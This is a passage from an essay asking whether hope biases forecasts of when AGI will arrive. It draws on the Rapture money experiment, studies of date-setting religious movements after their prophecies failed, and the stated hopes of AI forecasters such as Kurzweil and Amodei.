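But taxpayers decide when to file, and someone owed money has a good reason to hurry. Krizan and Windschitl left such tasks out of their review because wanting to finish early can make it reasonable to expect to do so. The comparison also relied on refunds people already expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Like taxpayers, an AI researcher who longs for AGI has some control over the timing, though only a little, since working harder might bring it slightly closer, but a retired enthusiast has none.

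### The Rapture experiment

Harold Camping, the president of a Christian broadcasting network called Family Radio, taught that God would carry the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011, an event known as the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer on Earth for five months, until God destroyed it on 21 October. Camping arrived at the year by dating Noah's flood to 4990 BC and counting forward 7,000 years. In a 1992 book he had proposed September 1994, but without claiming to be certain. He said there was no longer any question about the 2011 date, and Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

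Anyone who believed Camping should have expected money to be useless to them after 21 May, whether they went to heaven or stayed for the horrors on Earth. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to measure belief in *The Economics of Faith*. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day but hold that nobody can know the date.

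Each person received a sheet showing amounts from $1 to $500 and circled the ones they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A coin toss decided whether their choices would count. If they did, a researcher drew one of the amounts at random. If the person had circled that amount, they received a cheque for it, payable in four weeks. Otherwise, they received a $5 cheque they could cash at once. Exaggerating could not get anyone a better deal, because the circles did not affect which amount the researcher drew.

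Of the 23 Family Radio members in the analysis, all but one preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500 later. The exception was willing to wait for $200. Among the 29 Adventists, the median person was willing to wait for $7.

Let *p* be the chance, in a member's own estimation, that money will still matter in four weeks. The promise of $500 is then worth 500*p* dollars on average. Leaving ordinary impatience aside, a member who prefers $5 now must think that

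*500p < 5, so p < 0.01*

The member gives the world less than a 1% chance (*p*) of carrying on as usual. Impatience changes this only slightly. The median Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as equal to $5 now, so later money counted for five-sevenths of its face value. Adjusting for this raises the limit on *p* to 1.4%, so the member must be at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture.

The members made these choices privately and with real money, so their faith was probably not just a show for their friends. Distrust of the researchers' cheques is also an unlikely explanation, because the Adventists were happy to wait for theirs. A more serious worry is that members may have seen choosing the later money as a lapse of faith. If they believed that only full faith would save them, even someone with private doubts might have refused $500 to avoid risking their place in heaven. Augenblick and colleagues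 wanted to offer much larger sums, but research ethics rules and their budget prevented it. The sample was also small, and about half of those approached declined after reading the consent form. Some people said the experiment was too much like gambling, or like working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may have stayed out.

The researchers also varied the expected cost of acting on the belief. For some people, the choice counted if one coin came up heads, a 50% chance. For others, it counted only if four coins in a row did, a chance of about 6%. Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79 from the draw, $74 more than the $5 on offer. If the world carried on, insisting on the $5 therefore cost a member an average of $37 in the 50% version and less than $5 in the 6% version. Although this cost was eight times as high for one group as for the other, the two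 groups' choices did not differ detectably. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) reached the same conclusion in the published version.

If people hold hopeful beliefs only because the stakes are so low, some members should have abandoned theirs when the stakes rose. In the previous section's worked example, higher stakes pull belief back towards the evidence. But they can do this only if the believer still has some doubt. A member who was certain of the Rapture thought a $500 cheque would be worthless, and so expected to lose nothing by refusing it, however the coins fell.

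There are also more ordinary explanations. With about a dozen members in each version, the experiment could easily have missed one or two who would have wavered. Augenblick and colleagues also suggest that people may need more time to adjust a belief when the price of holding it changes.

The experiment does not show that hope produced the members' certainty, because it did not randomly assign their faith. Some members were also unsure whether they would be saved, so the prophecy might have been terrible news for them. They may have believed it because they trusted Camping and his reading of the Bible.

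After 21 May, the researchers could no longer easily contact the members, so they studied 1,538 messages that followers posted on an online forum in the month before the date and the month after. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Followers soon endorsed the idea in eight other posts. After midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Followers kept proposing new times, usually within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place, a claim nobody could check.

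### From the laboratory to distant dates

The laboratory effects are mostly modest. Mayraz found a gap of £452 between people with opposite wishes, so each group's predictions were perhaps 2% of the price range away from what indifferent people would have predicted. If a forecaster thinks AGI could arrive at any time in the next hundred years, a shift of 2% of that range would move the date by two years, which is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The dart players' effect of 3 to 10 points is also much smaller than the 20-point rise, from 30% to 50%, in the previous section's example.

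The effect looks much larger among football fans. If half of neutral people would pick a certain team, odds four times as high mean that 80% of its fans would. Part of the difference comes from the question, since a fan who thinks a game is close needs only a slight bias to change which team they pick. Still, the fans already cared about their teams before the study, whereas Mayraz's students had been bakers only for an hour in a laboratory. People who hope that AI will save their lives are more like the fans in this respect.

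Other features of AI timelines also favour a larger bias. The evidence is ambiguous, and ambiguity increased the effect in both Mayraz's experiment and Engelmann and colleagues'. Forecasters also have years to choose what to read and whom to talk to, so a wish has many more chances to influence which evidence they see than it had with a jar of beads. On the other hand, forecasters who publish detailed reasoning expose it to critics who don't share their wish, and participants in the experiments faced no such critics.

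The Rapture experiment is the closest in subject, but its method works only when the predicted date is near. Suppose someone expects AI to make money pointless and prefers $100 now to $500 in twenty years. If they could earn 5% a year, the $100 would grow to $265, so their choice implies that they see less than a 53% chance (265 divided by 500) of having any use for money by then. If they could earn 8%, it would grow to $466, and the limit would be 93%. Over the four weeks in the Rapture experiment, allowing for impatience moved the limit only from 1% to 1.4%. Over twenty years, the same choice could come from a firm believer in the singularity, someone who wants the money sooner, or a seventy-year-old who doesn't expect to live that long.

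## Religious movements that set dates, before and after the dates passed

Harold Camping's followers were one of many millenarian movements, which expect a sudden, collective and imminent transformation of the world that will save their members. When such a movement names a date, members may give up jobs, savings and reputations, which researchers could not require in a laboratory experiment. Scholars have studied how some of these movements chose their dates and, in more detail, what believers did when the dates passed.

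### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, took his date from a verse in the Book of Daniel about a sanctuary that will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Like many Protestants of his time, he read each prophetic day as a year. He began the count in 457 BC, when he believed a Persian king had ordered the rebuilding of Jerusalem, and he took the cleansing to mean Christ's return to Earth:

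*2,300 − 457 = 1843*

Miller first did this calculation in 1818, when he was 36. He later specified the twelve months from March 1843 to March 1844. When that period passed without the predicted event, his followers already had a correction. The calendar has no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so they reasoned that the 2,300 years ended in 1844 rather than 1843. They settled on 22 October, which they believed was that year's Day of Atonement, when the Jewish high priest used to enter the innermost room of the temple.

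Miller's date fell within the lifetime of almost everyone who heard him preach. Millerites expected that believers still alive on that date would receive immortal bodies without dying, and that those who had already died would lose little, because Christ would raise them from their graves. In this respect, they had less reason to want an early date than someone who hopes for mind uploading, which can't help a person who dies the year before it arrives.

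In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, J. Gordon Melton (1985) puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000. After the October 1844 date passed, Miller admitted his mistake, but most of the others were not ready to give up the belief that Christ would soon return. Some chose new dates, including one in 1854. Each time a date failed, fewer people accepted the next.

Hiram Edson gave a more durable answer. A group of Millerites had waited in his barn until midnight on 22 October, and the next day, on his way to comfort other believers, he arrived at an explanation. They had expected Christ to come out of a temple in heaven, as the high priest came out to the people, but Edson decided that Christ had instead gone into its inner room that day to begin work there. On this account, the date was correct and the event had happened where nobody on Earth could see it. Those who accepted this became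 the Seventh-day Adventists, the church whose members were content to wait four weeks for their money in the Rapture experiment.

Melton cites the millions of present-day members of churches descended from the Millerites as evidence that the movement survived, but these members joined long after the prediction failed. The Seventh-day Adventists had about 3,500 members when they formally organised in 1863, so most of the original 50,000 Millerites had gone elsewhere.

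### The Jehovah's Witnesses

The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived more failed dates than any other movement of their size. According to Abrahams's *The Pain of the Millennium*, their founder, Charles Taze Russell, began publishing *Zion's Watch Tower* in 1879, and the movement had over two million members by 1974.

Russell took his main date, 1914, from an Adventist writer in the 1870s. It rests on another passage in Daniel, in which a king loses his throne for "seven times". If a "time" is a year of 360 days, and each day again stands for a year, seven times last 2,520 years. Russell counted them from the fall of the last king in Jerusalem, which he put in 606 BC:

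*2,520 − 606 = 1914*

This calculation also wrongly includes a year zero, and should have given 1915. The Witnesses corrected the error in the 1940s, but unlike the Millerites they kept the end date and moved the start to 607 BC. Historians put the fall of Jerusalem in about 587 BC, and starting there would give 1934. A method with so many adjustable parts leaves room for the kind of reasoning Kunda describes.

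According to JWfacts, a website critical of the movement, Russell's readers expected all earthly governments to fall, the dead to rise, and the world to become a paradise by the end of 1914. Instead, the First World War began that year, which could be seen as the beginning of the end. The Witnesses now teach that Christ began to rule invisibly from heaven in 1914.

More dates followed. *The Finished Mystery*, a 1917 book quoted in *Part 3* of Alan Feuerbacher's survey of the movement's predictions, promised that the most faithful believers would go to heaven in spring 1918. The book's reason for that date was that it fell exactly halfway between autumn 1914 and autumn 1921, which the movement already thought important.

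Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, then chose 1925. The Israelites were supposed to hold a jubilee, a year of release from debts and bondage, every fifty years. Rutherford counted seventy jubilees, or 3,500 years, from 1575 BC, when he believed Israel had entered the promised land. Conway Hall dates his slogan "Millions now living will never die!" to 1920. The slogan explicitly offered personal transcendence, since a listener needed only to live five more years to avoid death.

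The Witnesses arrived at 1975 by counting from the creation of Adam, which they put in 4026 BC. Six thousand years of human history would end in 1975, and the seventh thousand would be Christ's reign, just as the sabbath follows six days of work. Watchtower Documents' *The WTS and the End of the World*, also by critics, credits the idea to a 1966 book by Fred Franz, who later became the movement's president. By then its leaders had learned not to print an explicit prediction, but nearly every Witness expected the end by 1975.

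The movement's own history, in the Watchtower online library, quotes a member who lived through 1925. He recalls that those who had trusted in Jehovah "remained steadfast" and went on preaching. His claim is almost true by definition, because anyone who stopped preaching would not count as having trusted in Jehovah.

Outside researchers found more damage. In a 1970 review of the movement's history, the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt found that it recruited less actively after its predictions failed. Richard Singelenberg found in 1989 that the failed 1975 prediction had also hurt recruitment among Dutch Witnesses. Worldwide, the number of active Witnesses fell slightly in the late 1970s before growing again. These totals don't measure how many individuals kept their faith, because new recruits can replace disappointed members who leave. Watchtower Documents describes newer members who were surprised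 to learn how many dates had already failed.

George Chryssides argues in *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) that the Witnesses have changed their dates more because they revised their biblical chronology than because predictions failed. He adds that they treat prophecy mainly as a way of finding God's plan in history. This may well describe how the Witnesses see their own revisions, but the change from 606 to 607 BC shows that revising the chronology can also preserve a predicted date.

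For much of the twentieth century, the Witnesses also taught that the end would come within the lifetime of people who had been alive in 1914, which set a deadline without an exact year. As those people died, the deadline became harder to keep, and in 1995, when the youngest of them were about 81, the movement stopped tying the end to their lifespan. It later introduced what JWfacts calls an "overlapping generation", which adds younger people whose lives overlapped with those of the first group. Living members could still hope to see the end, but they could no longer calculate when it had to come.

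### Dorothy Martin's group

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is about a much smaller group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian.

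The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They described what followed in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

Festinger and colleagues were testing a theory that people feel discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, when something they believe conflicts with something else they know. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy can't easily discard the belief when it fails, so they may try to persuade others, whose agreement would make the belief seem more likely to be true. The researchers therefore predicted that failure would strengthen believers' faith and make them recruit harder if five conditions were met. Believers had to be deeply convinced, to have done things for the belief that were hard to undo, and to have fellow believers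 around them. The prediction had to be specific, and its failure undeniable.

In the book's account, Martin's followers had shown little interest in converts and had turned most reporters away. On the night of 20 December they removed all metal from their clothes, a requirement for boarding the saucers, and waited, but no saucer came. Before dawn, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The followers who had stayed were delighted and began to telephone the newspapers.

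Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that this account is largely false and that its authors knew it. Kelly, an independent scholar, read the researchers' notes in Festinger's papers, some of which the University of Michigan had only recently unsealed.

The notes show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead had sent announcements of the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed them in September and October. Festinger and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had published the first announcement. In their own notes, Festinger and Schachter called the group's efforts to persuade some teenagers who visited before the flood date "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids."

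Kelly also compares the published book's accounts of two visits. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. Festinger and colleagues treated the first visit as part of a period with little recruiting and the second as a sign of the new enthusiasm.

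The researchers also influenced the events they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken was a high-ranking spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken criticised her first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up "just about everything" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing. The result was the message that God had spared the world. One paid observer also pretended to receive messages from space, and discouraged a psychologist who had come to check on the Laugheads' children.

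Despite this encouragement, the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She taught for decades under another name, but Kelly found no mention of the flood or the reprieve in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled. He also found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted or that they kept promoting the prophecy.

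Some scholars think Kelly claims too much. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds the focus on recruiting narrow. He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly answers that they already believed in UFOs before the prophecy, so only continued faith in the flood and the reprieve would count. The Debrief also notes that Martin's retraction was not a plain admission of error. Laughead also hedged, suggesting that "our spirits" might have been lifted, much as Edson had kept the Millerites' date by reinterpreting what happened on it.

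The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones defends the wider theory, which has support from many laboratory studies unrelated to Martin. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, he says that Festinger and colleagues never claimed that belief always grows stronger after a prophecy fails, or stays strong forever. *Prophecy and Dissonance (2009)* contains a related complaint that scholars have reduced the study to its claim about recruiting.

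These are good reasons not to reject the theory of cognitive dissonance, but they don't make this case study reliable. The researchers encouraged the group's belief just when they wanted to observe it, so the enthusiasm of the next few days is poor evidence of what believers do when left alone. The group's break-up is also imperfect evidence, since Martin left Chicago because she feared the authorities would put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting in court to keep their children. Festinger and colleagues blamed these troubles for the end of the movement.

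### Two groups in fallout shelters

Other researchers have looked for the same effect in groups they influenced less. In the first such study, published in 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal church whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to have foretold a nuclear war. On 4 July, 135 members went into underground shelters, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days. When they came out, Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and they shouted that they had. They reread the prophecies, decided that God had never promised an immediate attack, and concluded that he had been testing their faith. They still believed that war was coming, but they did not try to win converts, even though reporters were there.

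*When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) describes, from inside the shelters, how a prophecy of nuclear war failed. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a breakaway sect of the Baha'i faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia. He combined passages from the Bible and Baha'i writings with measurements of the pyramids, and by 1971 he was predicting a nuclear war in 1980. He later specified that the bombs would fall on 29 April at 5:55 in the afternoon. He predicted that a third of humanity would die in the first hour, and that after twenty years of disasters the survivors would enjoy a thousand years of peace. Members who won converts could expect a high position in the new kingdom.

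About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. They met all five conditions in *When Prophecy Fails*. Many had moved to Missoula to be near Jensen or gone into debt to build shelters, and he had staked all his teachings on the date.

At 5:55 nobody in the community shelter remarked on the time. That evening, some believers ate at a restaurant, mostly in silence. Jensen moved the start of the war to 7 May, and then to 22 or 23 May, a suggestion he later described as "grasping at straws." When the group finally met on 16 May, he urged them to teach as never before and brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. Attendance fell from about 80 at the supper on the night before the war was due to 36 on 16 May and 11 at a meeting in late September.

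Low attendance did not always mean lost faith. Six months after the prediction failed, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen. But the whole Arkansas group had left him, as had most believers in Colorado and Wyoming. Balch and colleagues largely blame poor communication for the demoralisation. Mrs. Shepard's shelters had an intercom, and Martin's followers were in one house, so both leaders could explain the failure quickly. Jensen's followers were scattered and got his explanations late, by word of mouth.

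In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) followed Jensen's sect through twenty predictions. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts. They responded to each failure with new press releases, and in 1994 Chase boasted of "a 100 percent track record!"

Ordinary members had become harder to excite. In 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to break up and strike the Earth, they discussed comets eagerly but built no shelters. This time they also prepared excuses before the date, suggesting that God might be testing them or that Jensen was "only a man". By the mid-1990s most of them still believed in Jensen's mission, but they ignored the dates and spent their time on committees, a choir and a television programme. One member told the researchers that he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000, but they found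 no one else who still attached much importance to the predictions.

### How often movements survive

Melton concluded from cases like these that failure rarely destroys a religious group. He argued that outsiders notice only the prediction, while members also have a system of belief and a circle of friends to fall back on when a date fails. He suggested that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because believers often decide that it came true in some invisible way. Lorne Dawson, who reviewed the research in 1999, thought that Festinger and colleagues had overemphasized recruiting but were right that many groups survive.

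Kelly (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that a failed prophecy usually ends the group. He argues that scholars have missed this because of survivorship bias: they draw conclusions from the groups that lasted because those that vanished left fewer records. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups set dates and 20 survive. If scholars hear about 18 of the survivors but only 8 of the 80 that dissolved, they will see a survival rate of 69% (18 of 26) instead of 20%.

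Kelly argues that collapse is the most common outcome even among the groups that scholars did study. He rechecked five cases that Melton had used to show survival. Two had collapsed immediately, one had lost a large part of its membership, and he could not find out what happened to another. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although according to the source he used, it no longer existed.

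The two sides also mean different things by survival. Festinger and colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement had "virtually disappeared" by spring 1845, while Melton counts it as a success with millions of heirs. Jensen's sect still existed in 1996, but it had lost its Arkansas and Wyoming branches and was much less interested in dates, so a scholar could reasonably count it as having survived or not.

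A group that collapses after a failed date may have collapsed for other reasons. According to a history that Kelly quotes, local flying-saucer clubs were generally short-lived, some lasting no more than a few months, and their troubles included personality conflicts and resentment over rank. Martin's group might therefore have broken up soon even without the failed date. Measuring the effect would require comparing groups that set dates with similar groups that didn't, and counting how many of each were left after, say, five years. Without such a count, Kelly's evidence is enough to reject the claim that groups generally survive a failed date, but not to establish how much a failed date adds to the risk of collapse.

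Kelly also finds that groups do better when their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it rests on a leader's private revelations. This agrees with Melton's point about wider beliefs, and the cases described here mostly fit. Martin's followers had only her messages, whereas Adventists and Witnesses could blame their own reading of the Bible without rejecting it. Jensen's followers in Missoula went back to ordinary Baha'i teachings. Lubavitch, a movement of Orthodox Jews, many of whom believed that their leader was the Messiah, had an even older tradition behind it. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails* reports that after the leader died without revealing himself as the Messiah, his followers continued their missionary work as actively as before.

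### Responses to failure

In 1972 Zygmunt described three ways groups adapt to a failed prophecy. They can admit they got the date wrong, blame some force for interfering with the timetable, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. The cases add two more responses, falling silent and leaving, which are easier to overlook because people seldom announce them.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
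| A new date | Some Millerites chose 1854. Jensen moved the war by eight days, then by about two weeks. |
| Reinterpretation | Edson placed the event of 1844 in heaven. Jensen claimed that a "spiritual stone" had struck the Earth in 1986. |
| Blame | Witnesses blamed their own understanding of the Bible. A follower of Jensen thought the members had been too weak spiritually. |
| Silence | Martin's later teachings leave out the flood. |
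| Departure | All of Jensen's followers in Arkansas left him. |

People often combined these responses or moved from one to another. Jensen tried two new dates in the first month before declaring that the war would not come until the sect had recruited 144,000 people. Camping's movement likewise moved from proposing new times to claiming an invisible judgment. New dates seem to be a temporary measure, because each one can also fail. Adventists, Witnesses and most of Jensen's followers all eventually kept their hope without setting a date.

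Many of these believers gave up the date within weeks but never gave up the hope, which bears on the claim that hopeful people are slow to give up a failed date. A researcher who asked them in 1981 whether they still expected Armageddon would have recorded persistent belief. If the researcher had asked for the year, the answers would have varied widely. Balch and colleagues heard answers ranging from "within a year" to "the turn of the century".

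### Hope as a cause

None of these researchers measured how much members wanted the prophecy to come true. They inferred it from what the prophecy promised, which is risky when the prophecy also threatened terrible things. Jensen's followers hoped to live in a world at peace, but they also expected a third of humanity to die. It would be hard to tell from the records which of them joined out of longing and which out of fear.

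Ordinary churches are the clearest evidence that hope alone does not lead people to set dates. Vast numbers of Christians hope for Christ's return and eternal life, and most have never named a year. Seventh-day Adventists kept the Millerites' hope but stopped setting dates. The people who did set dates also had a method of calculation they had come to trust, usually learned from someone else. Hope may have made the method more attractive, but we cannot tell from the records what year Miller or Russell would have reached without that hope.

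The dates fall suspiciously well within the lifetimes of the people who proposed them. Miller was 36 when he calculated a date 25 years ahead, and Russell was 24 when he adopted one 38 years ahead. Franz was in his early seventies when he drew attention to a date nine years away. The wait was shorter for the older men, as we would expect from Maes's observation.

But three famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a selection effect could easily create one. A preacher who announces that the world will end in 300 years gives nobody a reason to sell their farm, so he will probably attract no movement for sociologists to study. The recorded movements are those whose dates were close enough for followers to care about, whatever led the founders to choose those dates.

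The evidence suggests that people were slow to revise their beliefs for several reasons besides hope. When Laughead told Riecken that he could not afford to doubt, he was talking about what he had already lost, not the rescue he still wanted. Jensen and Chase had made their claims in public and had authority to protect, which may be why they defended the dates long after their followers had lost interest.

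Jensen's scattered followers are the closest thing to a comparison group. Believers in Missoula and Arkansas had heard the same prophecy, were promised the same reward, and saw the prophecy fail at the same minute. Nearly everyone in Missoula kept believing in Jensen, while everyone in Arkansas left. The Missoula believers lived near him and one another, and some had moved across the country to do so, so they may have been more devoted from the start. Still, if the hope of surviving into a better world were enough to keep people believing after a prophecy failed, at least a few in Arkansas should have stayed.

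## What AI forecasters have said they hope for

Some AI forecasters have told interviewers what they hope for, whereas researchers had to infer how much Miller's or Jensen's followers wanted the prophecies to come true. Ray Kurzweil has described his hopes to interviewers in detail for more than fifteen years.

### Kurzweil's plan

Kurzweil's father, Fredric, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kushner (2009) reports in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a Rolling Stone profile, that soon after college Kurzweil was looking for a way to bring him back to life.

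Ray Kurzweil still hopes to recreate his dead father. He keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will collect from Kurzweil's own brain. He has already made a chatbot from his father's writings.

He plans to stay alive until medicine reaches longevity escape velocity. In 2009, aged 61, he was taking 150 pills a day. By 2024 he was taking about 80, and he told The Guardian that "Cryogenic freezing is the fallback" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*). He meant cryonics, which preserves a dead person's body in the hope that later technology can revive it. He also intends to make an AI "replicant" of himself. At 77, he still expected technology to extend life indefinitely, and soon (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025).

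Few people have stated a hope of personal transcendence as plainly as Kurzweil. But a forecast can produce a hope as well as the reverse, so the order of events matters. Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that he first gave 2029 as the date for AGI in 1999, almost thirty years after his father died. His forecast may have strengthened his wish to overcome death, but it can't have created it.

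It is less clear which of Kurzweil's dates the wish would distort. He expects to reach escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, when he would be 81 to 87, and the singularity in 2045, when he would be 97. His survival depends mainly on the earlier event, so any distortion should be greatest there. His fallback is to have his body frozen and revived by a future AI, which makes an early date less important. He could die before that AI arrives and still hope to live again, much as the Millerites could if they died before Christ's return. He told Kushner that this "would be a setback". Still, he takes 80 pills a day, which suggests he is not content to rely on being frozen.

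Kurzweil also had a professional reason to make forecasts. As an inventor, he needed to know what components would be on the market when a product was ready, so he charted microprocessor speeds and extrapolated. Even so, Kushner heard "whispers" from colleagues about the singularity's convenient timing.

### From the Extropians to the AI laboratories

Kurzweil's hopes were common among the early transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 to cover topics including AI, life extension and cryonics. Adam Becker's chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes More in 1994 on the technology for transcendence: "we don't quite have the technology yet, but we can see it coming." The engineer Eric Drexler, who sometimes joined the Extropians' discussions, signed up for cryonics. He expected molecular machines to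 cure ageing and make advanced AI possible. Transhumanists therefore had several possible ways to escape death, and someone who trusted cryonics or molecular machines had less need for AI to arrive soon.

More recently, the heads of AI companies have said that AI could lengthen human lives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He wrote that human lifespans might double to 150, and that most people now alive might then reach "escape velocity", living long enough for further advances to keep extending their lives, although biology may not allow it.

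Amodei also lost his father young. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Riccardo Amodei died of a rare illness in 2006, and that a breakthrough made it 95% curable within four years. Amodei, then a graduate student, moved from physics to biology afterward. Fortune (2025) reports that his father's death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems".

Kurzweil wants to survive and to have his father back, whereas Amodei writes mostly about other people. He hopes that his friends' children will think of disease as people now think of scurvy. He says that benefiting personally would be "amazing", but that seeing long-held ideals come true will move people to tears. This hope for humanity could still make his forecasts earlier, whatever his age, because people die during every year of delay.

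Amodei's dates fit that description better than they fit Maes's observation. He was born in 1983, and he writes in the essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, decades before he would need it. But he assumes there that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and asks what would follow, without arguing for the date.

The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the wealthy funders of anti-ageing research. Such funding suggests an interest in longer lives, though not necessarily the funder's own. It is also weak evidence of when the funder expects advanced AI, since anyone certain that AI would soon cure ageing would have less reason to pay biologists to work on it now.

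### The comparison with religion

Jaron Lanier told Kushner that the singularity was a new religion, adding that "fanatics always think that the end of time comes in their own lifetime." Scholars have made the comparison more carefully. Robert Geraci, who studies religion, set it out in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, which is largely about Moravec, Kurzweil and writers like them. He argues that they share four features with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world:

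| Feature | In the religious writings | In the writings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A world divided in two | Good against evil | Machine against biology, mind against body |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer in a wicked world | People are trapped in weak and mortal bodies |
| A new world | The kingdom of God | A universe filled with machine intelligence |
| New bodies | Resurrection in a purified form | Robot bodies or uploaded minds |

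Geraci's comparison shows that the two groups want similar things, but none of these features specifies a date. A person could want all of them and still expect to wait a thousand years.

James Hughes, a sociologist who had helped to run a transhumanist organisation, came closer to addressing bias in a 2008 chapter, "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats". He warned that millennial thinking can make people too optimistic, too pessimistic or fatalistic, or convince them that their own small group will decide how history turns out. But he thought its energy could be useful if it pushed institutions to deal with real dangers.

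In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle", named after the initials of seven movements that include transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. They argue that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the race to build AGI. Like the religious writers Geraci discusses, the movements promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse. The paper criticizes people's reasons for building AGI and has little bearing on when they expect to succeed.

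Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that offers endless life and complete control over nature. He also objects to its "rhetoric of inevitability", in which technology follows a fixed course whatever people choose. Of all the features these critics describe, this one is the most relevant to forecasting, because someone who thinks the course is fixed may believe they can read the date off a chart and so be too sure of it, whether the date is early or late.

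### How far the comparison goes

Hopes for AI can resemble religious hopes for many reasons. Any technology that ended ageing would sound like salvation, because religions have long promised freedom from death. The campaign against smallpox also set out to rid the world of an ancient scourge, and it succeeded. Writers may also borrow religious images knowingly. Kurzweil once posed with a doomsday prophet's sandwich board bearing the title of his book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Amodei calls it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms". To show that a wish for salvation affects the predicted dates, critics would need to find something in the forecasts that the wish explains and the evidence does not.

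Defenders can also point out that the forecasts rest on things people can measure. Amodei joined the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, where he and his colleagues found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they used more data, more computing power and larger models. His short timeline extends that kind of trend. If such a trend breaks, anyone can see it, whereas Miller could not have measured anything before October 1844 that would have shown he was wrong.

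A trend yields a date only once the forecaster decides how far it has to go. Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need at least 10¹⁴ calculations a second to do what a human brain does, and up to 10¹⁹ to simulate one. Becker cites a 2008 study, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggested that the brain could easily be ten million times more powerful than even the higher figure. Suppose computers double in speed every eighteen months. Going from the lowest figure to the second takes about 16.6 doublings, and going from there to the third takes about 23.3:

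*16.6 × 1.5 ≈ 25 years*

*23.3 × 1.5 ≈ 35 years*

Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still give dates sixty years apart. A hopeful forecaster could reach the earlier date just by finding the lowest figure the most convincing. Recent forecasts also depend on judgement. According to Big Technology, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought that human-level AI needed further breakthroughs, while Amodei thought the path was fairly clear. Their disagreement could come from hope or from an honest difference of technical opinion.

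Becker thinks Kurzweil's trend is unsound. He argues that every exponential trend ends eventually, and that Kurzweil's chart of history leaves out milestones that don't fit, such as gunpowder and the railway. But critics can misjudge trends too. Becker quotes a 2024 warning from Rodney Brooks, who recorded Maes's talk, that another "AI winter" of stalled progress might be imminent, and two years later none had come.

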